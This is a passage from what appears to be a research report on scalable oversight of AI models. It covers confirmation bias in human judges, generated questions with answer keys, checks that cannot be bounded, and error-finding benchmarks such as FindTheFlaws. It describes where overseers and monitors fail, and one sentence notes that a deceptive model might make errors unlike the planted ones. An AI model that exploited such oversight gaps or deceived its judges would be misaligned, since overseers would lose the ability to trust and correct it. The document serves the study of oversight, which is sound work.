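Where no such program exists, the overseer can at least measure the overlap by giving all three models questions with trusted answer keys and counting how often they choose the same wrong answer. The result would apply only to questions that somebody can already answer, so the overlap on harder ones could be larger.

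### When the judge already trusts the model

An overseer who expects a model to be right may fail to notice when it is wrong. In their first study of confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right, and could question it for as long as they liked before choosing an answer.

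They were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

In the published figures, participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) in which the model's original answer was wrong. They must also have ended up wrong in about 103 of the 576 cases (18%) in which it was right. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, they lost more correct answers than they gained.

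This problem gets worse as the model improves. If the model had been right 95% of the time and the participants had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been about 80%. To be more accurate than such a model, a judge has to correct a share of its wrong answers that is more than 19 times the share of its right answers they reject.

Questioning exposed some errors. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant overcame the model's wrong answer. In 40 of them, the participant drew out a contradiction, pieced together the answer by asking in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model simply supported the right answer this time.

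Automating this skill was harder. Recchia and colleagues showed a model each participant's conversation and told it to imitate that person's questioning on 72 similar questions, where its usual accuracy was 75%. No participant's conversation raised its accuracy by ten points, although one raised it to 84.9%. Because there were 192 participants, the best result was probably partly luck.

Bowman and colleagues found that people and a model did better together than either did alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that participants were less likely to be right on factual questions after more than one exchange with the model. People may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. That would improve the combined score without anyone detecting a mistake, but it would stop working once the model knew everything its overseers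 did. The reanalysis cannot show whether this happened, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.

*How generated questions could reduce the bias*

A fixed answer key avoids part of the problem. The overseer sets the key before seeing the solver's answer, and a program compares the two, so the solver cannot earn a point with a persuasive explanation. If the key comes from a calculation or a known answer, the overseer's trust in the model does not affect the score.

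Bias can return when the overseer interprets the result. If a trusted model fails a question, the overseer may decide the question is faulty and remove it. This will often be correct, since strong solvers fail a large share of faulty questions, but it can remove evidence of a real weakness. An overseer could reduce this risk by having someone review disputed questions without knowing which answer is the solver's and which is from the key.

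Showing judges both sides may also help when the model's original answer is wrong. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They were more accurate than the others in those cases, but not clearly more accurate overall. In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave one group model-written guidance on how to research the model's own claims, which also brought no overall advantage.

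### When no cheap check exists

Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, calls a check bounded if it can confirm an answer without redoing the work that produced it, as differentiation does for an integral. Unbounded checks require nearly as much skill as the task itself, and sometimes more. Osano's examples of these include deciding whether a proof step is valid or only plausible, and whether growth is exponential or levels off.

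Suppose a pond starts with 100 fish and the population roughly doubles in the first year. A model could propose either of these formulas for the number of fish after $t$ years:

$$P(t) = 100\cdot 2^t \qquad\text{or}\qquad P(t) = \frac{10{,}000}{1+99\cdot 2^{-t}}.$$

The two formulas give 200 and 198 fish after one year, and 102,400 and about 9,100 after ten. An overseer can confirm that each formula solves its own growth equation, but needs to know something about fish, food and space to tell which equation describes the pond.

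Osano argues that AI is most useful for work that has no bounded check, such as loosely defined modelling and research-level arguments. If so, generated questions with reliable answer keys would cover the work that least needs new methods of oversight. The argument is about mathematics students who use AI, and Osano did not test it on overseers. It draws some support from a 2003 study in which undergraduates often judged proofs poorly and relied on features such as format and symbols.

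Relying on AI may also weaken the overseer. Osano cites a field experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students, in which unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor improved their practice work but lowered their scores on a later exam taken without it. A tutor that gave hints instead of answers did not lower their scores. The students were still learning the material, so experts might lose less.

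An overseer can build questions from known answers even when the task calls for judgement. For example, it could choose one of two laws of fish population growth, simulate several years of fish counts with random errors, and ask the stronger model which law produced them. Some questions can use data too sparse to decide between the laws, to test whether the model answers that it can't tell.

Such questions test whether a model can choose between laws that the setter thought of. A real pond might follow neither, for instance if a disease arrives in the fourth year. The overseer would therefore learn how often the solver is right about simulated ponds, but would still have to judge how closely the real pond resembles them.

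Osano recommends letting people delegate only what they can verify themselves. An overseer could apply the same rule to a strong model, but then it could not delegate much of the work it wanted the model to do.

### Testing the overseers themselves

*FindTheFlaws* provides datasets for measuring how well an overseer finds errors. They contain correct and flawed solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, law, programming and Lojban, and experts have marked or described the errors. Recchia and colleagues asked models to say whether each solution was flawed and, if so, what was wrong. The table compares the best model's results with human baselines, using the F1 score for judging whether a solution was flawed.

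| Material | Flawed or not: best model | Flawed or not: human baseline | Identifying the error: best model | Identifying the error: human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical examination answers | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether programs work | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Sentences about surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |

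The human baseline for the medical answers is one clinician, who scored 0.55, only a little better than the 0.44 for calling every answer correct. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that several clinicians working together might have done better. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

Deciding whether a solution is flawed and explaining why are different abilities. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at the first but worse at the second. An overseer that rejects bad solutions for the wrong reasons may be relying on clues that will be missing from harder problems, and its accuracy alone would not reveal this.

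An overseer also finds errors more easily when it has a correct solution for comparison. When the model o3 saw both a correct and a flawed solution to the science questions, its account of the first error matched the experts' in 79% of cases. The best model without the correct solution matched them in 69%. When a question is built from its answer, the overseer has the final result but often no worked solution, so it gets only part of this benefit.

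People or models deliberately introduced many of the errors in these tests, and a deceptive model might make different ones. A Claude model judged whether each explanation matched the expert's, so the grading may have favoured certain ways of describing an error.

The datasets would also allow a cheaper version of the sandwiching experiment, with models in place of people. On several datasets, Llama 3.3 70B was the weakest model, and at least one other model was clearly better than Llama but worse than the experts or the best model. This middle model could judge the solutions, and Llama could write questions to find out which of those judgements to trust. Researchers could then use the experts' annotations to check whether Llama's questions had helped. They could repeat this with stronger middle models to see how quickly the benefit shrinks, but only in fields where the annotations are still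 more reliable than the model being tested.
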